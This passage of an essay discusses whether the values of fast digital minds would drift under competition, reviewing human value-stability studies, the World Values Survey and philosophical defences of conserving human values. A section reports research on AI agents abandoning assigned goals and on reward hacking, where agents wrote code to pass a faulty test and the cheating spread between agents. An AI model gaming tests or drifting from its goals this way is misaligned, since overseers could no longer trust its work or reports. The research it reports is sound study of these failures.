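- *Guarding against drift.* A mind that doesn't care what its successors value saves the cost of making sure.

Carlsmith admits that the argument is slightly unfair, since it lets him pick the most awkward rival from all possible sets of values. Plenty of bad minds would have scruples or dependants too, and a real contest might include no locusts. But he also sees a steady pressure towards locusts, because most minds want money and power as means to other things, and a mind that starts to want them for their own sake gains a small advantage.

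He doesn't assume that a universe of locusts would be worthless. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locusts. He finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to stop rivals before they grow could also stop everything else from changing. His attitude seems right, but how much restraint is needed depends on the size of the handicap and how long the competition lasts.

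### A handicap of 1%

Suppose two lineages of digital minds start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it gains and doubles its holdings each round. The other spends 1% of its gains on music that earns it nothing, so its holdings grow by 99% a round. It therefore falls behind the first lineage by half a percent each round.

| Rounds | Music-lovers' share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
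| 10 | 48.7% |
| 47 | 44.1% |
| 100 | 37.7% |
| 233 | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Growth alone could never reach the last row, because even a lineage that began with a single atom would own all 10^70 atoms in the galaxy after about 233 doublings. Lineages that already filled the solar system, with its 10^56 or so atoms, would have only about 47 doublings left, and the music-lovers would still finish with 44% of everything. They can therefore keep a large share despite a 1% handicap if minds race for unclaimed matter and then keep what they have claimed. If minds can go on taking matter from each other, however, the number of rounds has no limit. If each round favours the growers as much as before, the music-lovers' share shrinks towards zero, dropping below 1% after about 920 rounds.

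The music-lovers could avoid the handicap by saving first and spending later, following the strategy-stealing assumption. If they reinvest everything for 100 rounds, they still own half of all resources and can spend that half on music. If they had instead spent 1% as they went along, they would have about 61% as much left, and would have spent only another 0.6% on music by then.

In an economy that doubles every three weeks, as Hanson expects of ems, 100 doublings take less than six calendar years. Minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as about 5,750 years without music, and they would still have to want it at the end. If 1% of the patient lineage stops caring about music in each round but keeps saving out of habit, then after 100 rounds only 37% of the lineage's resources belong to minds that still want music. The lineage that spent as it went does better,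 with resources equal to 61% of the patient lineage's total, provided that regular listening kept its love of music alive. In this example, saving first leaves more resources with minds that want music only if fewer than about 0.5% lose interest per round.

The patient lineage could instead use some of its resources to prevent the loss, for example by checking each new copy against an archived original. If that reduces its growth by 1%, the table above applies to it again. This time waiting can't help, because a lineage has to check its copies while it grows. For fast minds, this makes the growth lost to guarding against drift the most serious of Carlsmith's handicaps. It applies to every mind that cares what its successors will value, including one that wants paperclips.

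### What competition has already produced

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that Alexander's story must be incomplete, because human values came out of harsh competition. Evolution produced love and curiosity in animals that were usually close to starving.

He starts with plankton. A great many kinds coexist, although they float in much the same water and compete for the same sunlight, and one might expect the best kind to have replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything. A species that spreads also creates openings for others, some of which evolve to exploit it, so its advantage tends to shrink as it becomes more common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. If it works among minds too, competition need not make them all alike.

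Millidge then argues that cooperation is an effective way to compete, since a group whose members help each other will beat individuals who fight among themselves. Affection keeps useful partners together, play and curiosity make animals explore, and anger and envy lead them to punish cheats. Many other mammals have versions of these drives, and human cultures later refined these drives into ideals such as honour, justice and liberalism. He thinks a society of competing AIs might develop something similar for the same reasons.

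Millidge thinks that when competition eases and leaves spare resources, values mostly drift towards things that nobody would want, whereas Alexander thinks that art and philosophy flourish. One reader replied that neither ease nor competition reliably produces anything good. Millidge largely agreed, and claimed only that competition can produce good things and once did.

The cooperative values he has in mind evolve only under certain conditions, and he is unsure whether digital minds would meet them.

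| Condition | Why it matters | What digital minds might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One mind might become stronger than all the rest combined |
| Gains from working together | Otherwise there is nothing to share | Minds with a single fixed goal have less to trade |
| Cheating is possible but punishable | Much of morality exists to control it | If minds can read each other, cheating and the values that control it may both disappear |
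| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | Long lives and good memories strengthen this condition |
| Good communication | Partners can bargain and make plans | Minds could send each other their thoughts directly |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "never steal" save effort | A mind might work out exactly when stealing pays |

Three of these changes would probably increase cooperation, and Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate much better than humans do. But copying complicates the role of reputation, because a copy that will soon be switched off has little reason of its own to protect its good name unless it cares about its original.

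Speed most directly affects how much a mind can compute. A fast mind would have days of subjective time to think during even a short conversation with a human trading partner, so it may not need a rule of thumb about honesty. It gains much less against an equally fast rival, because the rival is using the same time to anticipate it. Fast minds might therefore keep following simple rules with each other but abandon them with slow minds, which would be bad for unmodified humans.

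Several of Millidge's critics think he has explained cooperation but not values. People cooperate for different reasons. Some value a friend for the friend's own sake, while others keep a friendship only as long as it benefits them. Competition rewards both while they behave alike, but if circumstances change, it rewards the second kind. A clever mind that can calculate when to explore and whom to help doesn't need an inborn liking for play or company. Corporations already have reputations, keep contracts and form alliances, and a world of only corporations might be very cooperative but have nobody in it to enjoy the results.

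The critics also point out that cooperation has seldom extended far beyond those with something to offer. Humans became good at working together and used that ability to farm other animals. Millidge suggests that people connect their brains to the AIs so that they can take part. That might protect those who did it, but they would no longer be unmodified humans.

I am convinced by Millidge's argument that competition need not end in a universe of identical replicators. But it gives much less reason to expect the winners to care about anyone for their own sake.

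### Whether values can escape competition

Competition could stop affecting which values survive if minds learned to guarantee that every copy, upgrade and colony they made would keep their values. Any mind with enough foresight would then act like the growers for as long as necessary and use its gains afterwards. Competition would still determine which tactics were common, but the mixture of values would stay as it was when the guarantee became available. Many writers on the long-term future assume that something like this will happen, either because one AI takes control or because an economy of AIs learns to delegate perfectly.

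Those who expect competition to go on shaping values reply that guaranteeing what its descendants will value will slow a mind down. A mind that wants descendants who love music has to test a promising new design before adopting it, while a mind that wants powerful descendants, whatever they value, can adopt it today. The reckless mind's successors will sometimes turn against it, but that is no loss by its own standards. Countries that founded colonies are a loose parallel. Many of the colonies broke away, but those countries still shaped the world more than others that never took the risk. Today's most powerful societies are also not the ones that work hardest to control what their members believe.

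Competition would not favour complete carelessness about values either. A mind whose successors did not resemble it at all would leave nothing that counted as its lineage. The most successful minds would presumably keep their values fairly stable without trying to preserve them perfectly, and the degree of stability would depend on their situation. Where there is unclaimed matter or an untried kind of mind to exploit, a lineage that pauses to check its successors may lose the opportunity to a rival. Where everything already has an owner, it loses less by being cautious. Values would therefore be least secure during the early rush for resources.

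Distance makes binding harder. The nearest other stars are more than four light years away, so a colony there that asked for instructions would wait over eight calendar years for a reply, or more than 8,000 subjective years at a thousand times human speed. The founders would have to get its values right before the colonists left. Millidge suggests that a mind that expected its colonies to diverge might decide not to send any. But that would leave the stars to minds that were not concerned about divergence.

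A single world power could forbid reckless copying, as Bostrom and Alexander hoped, but some of its own parts might start to multiply at the expense of the whole. Millidge compares this to cancer, which bodies have to keep suppressing even though all their cells descend from a single cell. A power that suppressed all internal competition might decay without it.

Competition need not lead to one fixed result, even if it never ends. A mind has to cope mostly with other minds, so many different mixtures of minds could be stable, and early choices could affect which one comes about. Animals still have body plans that are hundreds of millions of years old, despite constant fierce competition. People who take this view put less effort into giving AIs a permanent goal and more into creating successors whose lives would be good in themselves. Their favourite example is whole-brain emulations, which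 would start with human values and could look after their own interests.

Neither side needs to be completely right, because guaranteeing that values are preserved could slow growth only slightly. In the example of the two lineages, checking that reduces growth by 1% lowers a lineage's share from 50% to 44% over the 47 doublings between a full solar system and a full galaxy. Checking that reduces growth by 10% lowers the share to 8%. Copying stored values accurately should take very few resources, but nobody knows how many it would take to check the values of a successor much cleverer than its makers. A rule requiring every lineage to carry out the same checks would remove the disadvantage. Minds that cared what their successors valued would have good reason to agree to such a rule, but others would have to be forced to follow it.

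## What human lives, cultures and AI agents show about value change

The resources a lineage would need to guard its values depend on how fast values change when nobody is trying to change them. No mind has lived for a thousand years, so the evidence is indirect. Psychologists have followed people for up to 63 years, pollsters have asked the same questions across much of the world for four decades, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents drift from their goals during long tasks.

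### How far people change in a lifetime

Long-running studies often report a stability coefficient, the correlation between people's scores at two dates. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 if the early scores do not help predict the later ones. Most of these studies measure personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, rather than values.

One of the longest personality studies began in Scotland in about 1950, when teachers rated 1,208 pupils aged about 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and originality. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced the survivors, and 174 of them rated themselves on the same scale at 77. None of the six early ratings significantly predicted the later rating of the same characteristic. A more complex analysis that allowed for differences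 between raters found some stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood. This is weak evidence that people change completely, because teachers rating pupils may use the scale differently from 77-year-olds rating themselves.

Harris and colleagues also list earlier studies, and *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* adds two shorter intervals.

| People studied | Interval | Stability coefficients |
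|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 3 years | 0.68 on average |
| Medical students | 6 years | 0.56 on average |
| Men first tested in middle age | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Hawaiian schoolchildren | About 40 years | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates, from age 22 | 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Children first studied at 5 to 7 | About 50 years | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Scottish pupils, from age 14 | 63 years | None significant |

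The coefficients mostly fall as the interval grows, but not at a steady rate. If the medical students' changes had continued at the same pace, and their questionnaire was about as noisy as the one Harris and colleagues used, the coefficient after 45 years would be about 0.05. The Harvard graduates' coefficients were four to eight times that, so either change slows as people age or some part of personality hardly changes.

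Research on values usually relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten kinds of value, such as security, achievement and benevolence. He arranged them in four groups: conservation, openness to change, self-enhancement (success and power) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites an Australian study that found stability coefficients of 0.26 for power and 0.58 for self-direction after only two years. Much of that apparent change may be noise, because short questionnaires tend to understate stability. *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?* describes the same problem in measuring personality.

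Smallenbroek and colleagues had much longer records. They followed 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, starting at an average age of 28, and compared them with 19,566 people from a representative German survey that ran from 1990 to 2016. The survey used an older questionnaire, so they first gave both versions to another 1,027 people to check that the questionnaires measured similar things. All four groups of values changed up to about the age of 40. Conservation and self-transcendence became more important with age, while self-enhancement became less important. Values kept changing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study of Dutch people aged 16 to 84, also found that values changed in every generation, most among the youngest.

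Even if change slows with age, a very old mind could still change a lot, depending on how the pace slows. If the pace halved every ten years from the age of 20, all the change after 40, however long the person lived, would add up to a third of the change between 20 and 40. If the pace were inversely proportional to age instead, each doubling of age would bring as much change as the last, and someone who lived from 40 to 80,000 would change eleven times as much as they had between 20 and 40. Noisy questionnaires covering a few decades of adult life are a poor basis for choosing between these patterns.

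The studies also can't separate the effect of time itself from the effects of what happens to people during that time. The Dutch study lists three sources of adult value change that Schwartz proposed: upheavals such as war, physical decline, and events such as marriage or retirement. An emulation might avoid physical decline and never have children. Its values need not shift towards conservation values as a human's do, and they might stop changing earlier or later.

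Questionnaires are also limited as evidence about whether later values would be recognisable. Schwartz assumed that everyone holds all ten kinds of value and that people differ only in how they rank them. A survey built on that assumption can record a change of priorities but not an eleventh kind of value that nobody held before.

### Boredom or change

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that a mind that lives long enough must either change greatly or lose its reasons for living. His title refers to a play whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, becomes immortal at 42 and is tired of life by 342. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would reach that age in about four calendar months.

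*Immortality, Identity, and Desirability* (Altshuler, 2015) sets out the argument. Some desires, such as the wish for a comfortable bed, matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway. Others, such as the wish to finish a book or see one's children thrive, are reasons to stay alive, and Williams called these categorical desires. A person whose character stays fixed has a limited range of categorical desires and will eventually run out of them and become bored. A person whose character keeps changing can keep finding new ones, but after some thousands of years the new desires may have nothing to do with the old ones. The original person would then have no more reason to want that future than a stranger's.

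The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to the first half of the dilemma that people can enjoy many pleasures repeatedly, such as music and good meals, if they leave enough time between them. Digital minds could go further and delay boredom, like Moravec's patient. But this only partly escapes the dilemma, because removing boredom changes a mind's character and risks the endless repetition that Yudkowsky feared.

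Critics of the other half point out that people's aims change throughout ordinary life, usually gradually and for good reasons, and that few people see this as a reason not to grow old. Altshuler answers with Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his land to the peasants but expects to become a conservative who won't. The young man dreads the change, and the fact that it is gradual may make it worse. When he is old, he may think his younger self was foolish. Altshuler thinks the young man's forward-looking view is better suited to deciding whether an endless life is desirable, since anyone who waits to look back on one will always have to wait longer.

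Neither side has evidence about when boredom would set in. In a discussion of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's criticisms, IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, notes that nobody knows whether Elina's boredom at 342 is typical of what a real person would feel. Williams's argument is more useful as a warning about perfect stability, because a mind with permanently fixed aims might keep pursuing them long after it had stopped enjoying anything.

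### How long an emulated mind stays useful

Hanson has estimated that an em must retire after a few subjective centuries, but in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put a useful career at perhaps one subjective century, after which the em would move to a slower speed.

Both estimates rest on a general claim about complex systems. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) named it "Hanson's law of computing" in a blog post: any software, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile as people modify it. He contrasts this with "bit rot", in which software becomes useless because nobody updates it while the world around it changes.

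The comparison with software is loose, because old code is hard for engineers to understand and alter, which is different from being slow to learn. Old people do become less flexible, but some of that may come from ageing tissue that an emulation need not reproduce. The estimates are guesses about skill and provide little evidence about values, since a rigid mind might be bad at new jobs and still have the same values as before.

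Hanson expects most ems to be near their most productive age, 50 or more, and most to be temporary copies that end after a short task. After a thousand subjective years of em history, there might therefore be hardly any working minds with a thousand years of memories. The same experienced workers could start work again and again with the values they had at 50. Lasting change in values would then depend mainly on which minds people chose to copy and how they trained the next ones.

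### Forty years of national values

Cultures outlast individuals, so they may be a better guide to what happens over many lifetimes. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published an analysis of the World Values Survey, which interviews new representative samples in each round. They used answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022 to the 40 value questions included in every round. For each question, they calculated how far apart the countries' average answers were and whether the gap grew.

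The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. For example, between the survey's first round in each country and the latest, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The overall result held when Jackson and Medvedev limited the analysis to 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so new countries joining the survey don't fully explain it.

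The details do not fit random, independent drift well, although such drift would also push countries apart. The largest changes nearly all concerned personal freedom versus obedience, whereas random drift would not favour one kind of question. Nor would it move rich Western countries in the same direction while averages in Asia and Africa stayed fairly flat. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, which suggests that they influence one another or face similar circumstances.

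Wealth alone does not explain the changes either. Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Value change is probably best described as a response to changing conditions that depends on a country's history, with a random part too small to detect over forty years. Divergence is growing more slowly than before, but this does not distinguish between the explanations, because the distance between two random walks also grows at a slowing rate.

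If values respond mainly to conditions, subjective time is the wrong measure of how much a fast mind's values will change. Even Hanson's em economy, measured in a fast mind's subjective time, would grow no faster than the human economy did over the past century. Such a mind might see no more reason to revise its values in a subjective century than a person of the past century did, unless other fast minds changed its surroundings in ways other than economic growth.

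In *World Value Drift*, Hanson called the divergence mildly good news because much of the world is not following the West. He still thinks cultures vary far too little, and he expects ordinary people outside the West to follow their elites, whose values are closer to Western ones. Later evidence from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* shows more movement in a common direction. The study covers 25,422 people in 90 societies and 150 everyday norms, which are unwritten rules about how to behave in particular situations. The two results are compatible because people can become more relaxed about everyday manners while their countries move apart on divorce or euthanasia.

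### AI agents that lose their goals

Language models process text quickly, so researchers can run long tests on them in a short time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made four models act as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from unhappy investors then pushed it towards profit. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until it had raised enough money, then return to cutting emissions.

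All the agents drifted from their goals to some degree. The best, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), about the length of a novel. Agents often failed by omission, such as when they stopped buying polluting companies but did not sell the ones they already held.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with a single word fragment, repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone explained little of it. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. The agents seemed to continue whatever pattern they saw in their own past behaviour, although few of the correlations behind this explanation were statistically significant.

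Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued the drift, and others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. A capable successor can pick up a weaker predecessor's mistake just by reading its records, which is a risk for any institution that hands work from one mind to the next.

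### Cheating that spreads

The largest study of how behaviour passes between agents concerns cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report a task they could not complete.

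When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread of cheating, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

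Vaid used released models and never altered their weights, the numbers set during training that store what a model has learned, so whatever changed in this apparent rapid loss of values was in the text the agents were reading. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

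The agents had picked up a habit, or a belief about what was permitted, that mostly went away when the surroundings changed. People do something similar when they break a rule at one job because everyone else does, then follow it at the next. A lasting change of values should survive a move to new surroundings. The assigned goals in these experiments also may not have been values at all, since the agents received them as instructions. Arike and colleagues say they did not test goals that a model acquires in training.

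The difference could narrow. Each experience alters an emulation's simulated brain, so an emulation has no separate set of fixed weights. Developers also train new models on the output of old ones. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that entered shared memory or training data would produce lasting misbehaviour. If it did, a habit that one population picked up from its records could become part of what the next population wants.

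### Observations that would favour each view

Researchers would settle more questions about value change by tracking the same minds over long periods than by surveying different ones. The clearest test is the one described earlier, in which copies of one emulation live apart and researchers measure their values at intervals.

| What to observe | Unlimited drift | Bounded drift | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
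| Distance between the copies' values | Keeps growing | Grows, then levels off | Stays small |
| Distance from the original's values | Keeps growing | Stays within a range | Stays small |
| New kinds of value | Keep appearing | Appear rarely or soon fade | Do not take hold |
| After a persuasive argument or a shock | The new values become the starting point for further change | Values move back towards their earlier range | Values hardly move |

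The stability coefficients that psychologists report would not be enough to show whether drift is bounded, because they could fall to zero even if people gradually exchanged places within a range that never widened. Researchers would also have to measure the range, using questions open enough to detect values that nobody had listed in advance.

Researchers could test whether lived time alone changes values by keeping some copies of a digital mind in steady surroundings and exposing others to new technology, companions and kinds of work. If only the second group changed, the cause would be the new conditions rather than time. At a thousand times human speed, the copies would live 8,000 subjective years in eight calendar years, long enough to reveal even a weak influence on their values.

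## Whether present human values deserve protection

Even if fast minds would come to hold very different values, people need a reason to prevent that change. Several philosophers defend conserving present values without claiming that they are the best, a claim most past generations could have made about their own. They argue that people may protect what is theirs, or what already exists, while admitting that something better could replace it.

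### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) says there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Humans matter to one another, and he thinks that is enough. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without first asking how clever or self-aware the victims are.

Critics compare this attitude to racism. Williams replies that few racists ever thought skin colour was a sufficient reason by itself, and that when challenged they made false claims about intelligence or character. He thinks "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. He also doubts that anyone could live by the impartial alternative. He thinks a person who felt all the world's suffering as vividly as their own would find it unendurable and would annihilate the planet if they could.

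Williams's last thought experiment is close to the case of fast minds. Reasonable, benevolent aliens arrive who have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Moral principles that both species accept might support the collaborators. The same principles might even support removing humans, if the aliens judged human prejudices to be incurable. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is which side you are on.

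Emulations that had governed themselves for 10,000 subjective years could make the same offer. But they began as humans and might still consider themselves human, so people might disagree about who "we" are. And if loyalty allows unmodified humans to favour their own kind without a neutral justification, it allows the fast minds to do the same, and they would probably be stronger. Loyalty can help humans decide what to defend, but it gives the fast minds no reason to let them keep it.

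Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, doubt that belonging to a group alone justifies favouring its members. It is permissible to save your own brother instead of two drowning strangers, but not to save one stranger instead of two because the one shares your race. Loyalty to a group therefore seems justified only if the attachment is valuable in some way. They conclude that even if loyalty to humanity passes that test, it can at most set limits on enhancement.

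### Keeping what something better could replace

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He writes that people can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular valuable thing it is or because of its special relation to them.

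*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material and could make an even better *Eve*, but only by destroying *David*. On Cohen's view he should refuse, because the swap would treat *David* as a mere container for beauty. A wedding dress is an example of the second. Its owner may keep it even if she could have a finer one, because of her history with it.

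Cohen applied the idea to human beings too. He imagined a man who, much like Moravec's patient, replaces defective pieces of his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen called the scene ghastly. He also said that he would not want to eliminate all of humanity's bad features, partly because they are part of what makes humans the creatures we cherish.

As Pugh and colleagues point out, Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh this bias, although people should still regret what they lose. Whether to conserve something therefore depends partly on what would be given up to do so. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation could leave Earth alone and still use almost all of that light. Even a weak bias would justify that. Requiring every later mind to hold present human values could mean losing whatever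 better values would have achieved, so it would take a far stronger bias to justify.

How long people have valued something may also affect whether it deserves protection. In another version of the example, Michelangelo makes *Eve* from leftover material and immediately wants to destroy it to make something better. This seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, and Pugh and colleagues suggest that *David* has the stronger claim because people have admired it for so long. But if minds running at a thousand times human speed adopted a custom five calendar years ago, it would already have lasted 5,000 subjective years. If long attachment justifies protection, the fast minds' new values would soon deserve it too.

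Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a related problem for Cohen's principle, using one of Cohen's favourite things, All Souls College in Oxford. Suppose the college admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the result still has some value, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep it as it is and no reason to restore the old college. Applied to digital minds, the principle would count against changing their values today and, once they had changed, against changing them back, so it gives a reason to slow down whatever the values are.

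Nebel prefers the principle that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people have reason to preserve it when its preservation is good for it. This gives people good reason to protect living humans, since a longer good life is better for the person who lives it. But many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. If they are right, the principle gives no reason to create more humans, and so no direct reason to ensure that any exist in a thousand years.

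Nebel leans towards the broader view that works of art, friendships and ecosystems also have a good of their own. If so, a human culture might be worse off for ending. It is harder to see how a value such as promise-keeping could fare well or badly apart from the people and practices that embody it.

### A stake in those who come after

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be profoundly dismayed, although they would never experience the collision, and that few would add up the suffering and happiness it would prevent before deciding whether to be upset. He thinks that valuing something comes close to meaning that one wants it to last.

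The asteroid would also take away the point of some things people do while they are alive. His main example is cancer research, because its success may be far off and its benefits go to many people over a long time. People alive today therefore have a stake in the future that does not depend on their values being the best possible.

People's stake in what later minds are like depends on their projects. A composer who hopes for listeners in 500 years needs later minds that like music, but they could be digital. A cancer researcher needs later patients with bodies. A mathematician might be content with any successors who cared about proofs. Scheffler's argument supports wanting some continuity in what later minds care about, but not wanting them to share every present value.

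Scheffler's asteroid scenario is also an imperfect test, because the asteroid kills people's loved ones as well as ending what they value, and their reaction can't show which loss they mind more. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, makes a similar complaint about Scheffler's scenario from *The Children of Men*, in which the present generation dies out and has no successors. Isolating the loss of values would require a scenario in which everybody dies peacefully of old age and flourishing digital minds live on but find human concerns pointless. How many people would be dismayed by that is an empirical question, and Hiller recommends that philosophers who study such attitudes engage with social science.

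Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) is about people who might join those successors. Agar, a philosopher, accepts modest improvements but opposes "radical enhancement", which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for one species but not for another. Becoming posthuman could therefore be bad for a human even if the resulting life would be excellent for a posthuman, so the enhanced being's enjoyment does not settle whether a human has reason to become one. Bostrom would reply that a human might already be disposed to want such a life if they could appreciate it.

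He also offers a wager about uploading. If computers can't be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued, anyone who uploads and lets their body die is simply dead. By the time uploading is possible, medicine will probably offer a long and healthy biological life instead, so uploading would risk a great deal for a smaller gain.

Both arguments support letting people stay as they are. They give no reason to stop minds that were never human from existing or changing, because such minds have no human good to lose. Species membership is also a poor guide for emulations, which have human memories and attachments but no biology.

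### Four things that could be conserved

A policy of "protecting human values" could aim at any of four things, and the arguments do not support them equally.

| What to conserve | What the arguments support | What they do not support |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of unmodified humans | Letting them live and remain unmodified, especially when this costs others little | A duty to keep creating them for ever |
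| Their power | Enough to refuse changes to themselves and their communities | Authority over every other mind |
| Their present values | Keeping existing practices alive among people who value them | Making all new minds hold those values |
| The conditions under which values change | Time to reconsider, honest argument and a way to undo mistakes | Any particular outcome |

The case for protecting human existence is the strongest because loyalty, particular value and Agar's relativism all support it. It also gives limited support to protecting human power, because humans who survive only because fast minds allow it are like the people in Williams's story, who may keep their lives but lose whatever the aliens find inconvenient.

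Cohen's case for conserving valuable things supports protecting the values people already hold, but it does not by itself support spreading them. A town whose people keep promises for their own sake is an existing valuable thing, so Cohen would want it to survive. Giving the town's values to a million emulations that nobody has made yet would create new examples of something valuable, which is the kind of aim he contrasts with conservation. There may be other good reasons to do it, such as the town's safety.

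Protecting the conditions under which values change draws least on Cohen's argument and most on the possibility that present values are wrong. This position isn't neutral either, because insisting on honest argument and time to reconsider relies on values that later minds might also reject.

### Testing a limit on value change

People may prefer an arrangement simply because it is familiar. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is about the best one. Without such an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

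Suppose a treaty says that digital minds' values may change no faster than human values did over the past century, and inspectors can somehow measure this. Its supporters think a higher limit would be worse. The test is whether they think a lower one would be worse too. If morals had changed at a tenth of their actual speed since 1800, people today would have roughly the morals of the early 1820s, when slavery was legal in much of the Americas. Most supporters would presumably call that worse as well. They would then have to explain why the speed humans reached by accident is the right one.

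Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to limit change, and human societies have several. Humans evolved to live at a certain pace, and their values change more slowly after about 40, so a much faster society might leave older people behind. Changing the pace also has costs, and it can be risky if nobody can reverse it.

For fast minds, the present speed of change is unclear. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar century holds 100,000 subjective years. If the treaty measures change in calendar time, it allows the minds only one century's worth of change over those 100,000 years, which is much closer to a freeze than to anything humans have lived through. If it uses subjective time, it allows a thousand centuries' worth of change in one calendar century. Either version keeps the existing rate on one measure of time and departs from it a thousandfold on the other, so supporters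 can't defend the treaty simply by saying it leaves things as they are.

Bostrom and Ord's "double reversal test" adds an outside disturbance to their reversal test. Suppose an ageing population halves the speed at which a society corrects its moral mistakes, and the government sets up citizens' assemblies that restore it. When the population later grows younger, the assemblies push the speed above its old level. Should the government abolish them? Someone who says no seems to think that faster change is better, even if they would have rejected it at the start. But they may favour only change that comes from citizens' assemblies. The example suggests that the treaty limits the wrong quantity, since how values change matters at least as much as how fast they change.

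The test has less force against Cohen. It targets people who say that a change would have worse consequences overall, but Cohen can accept that the consequences would be better and still want to keep what exists. A conservative can therefore withstand the test by giving up the claim that present values would produce the best future. Pugh and colleagues suspect that Cohen's view may be nothing more than status quo bias, though they cite Nebel's argument that such a bias can be rational on conservative theories. In his lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), Scheffler considered whether his own view involves an irrational bias about time.

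### Past errors and future revolutions

A stronger objection to making values permanent is that many societies have confidently permitted things their descendants found monstrous. If the Romans could have made their values permanent, slavery and the killing of prisoners for entertainment might never have ended. Present societies probably make serious mistakes too, and making their values permanent would preserve those mistakes.

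Moral progress may be an illusion, as Moorhouse and MacAskill warned, but the disagreement between past and present moral views is still a reason to doubt present values. Aristotle defended slavery and modern opinion condemns it, both with confidence, so if there is a correct answer, one of them is badly wrong.

However, doubt about present human values is not evidence for the fast minds' values. After 10,000 subjective years, they could be making a mistake that requires more intelligence than any human society has had. The historical record is a reason to avoid any irreversible step, including letting the last people who remember the old values disappear.

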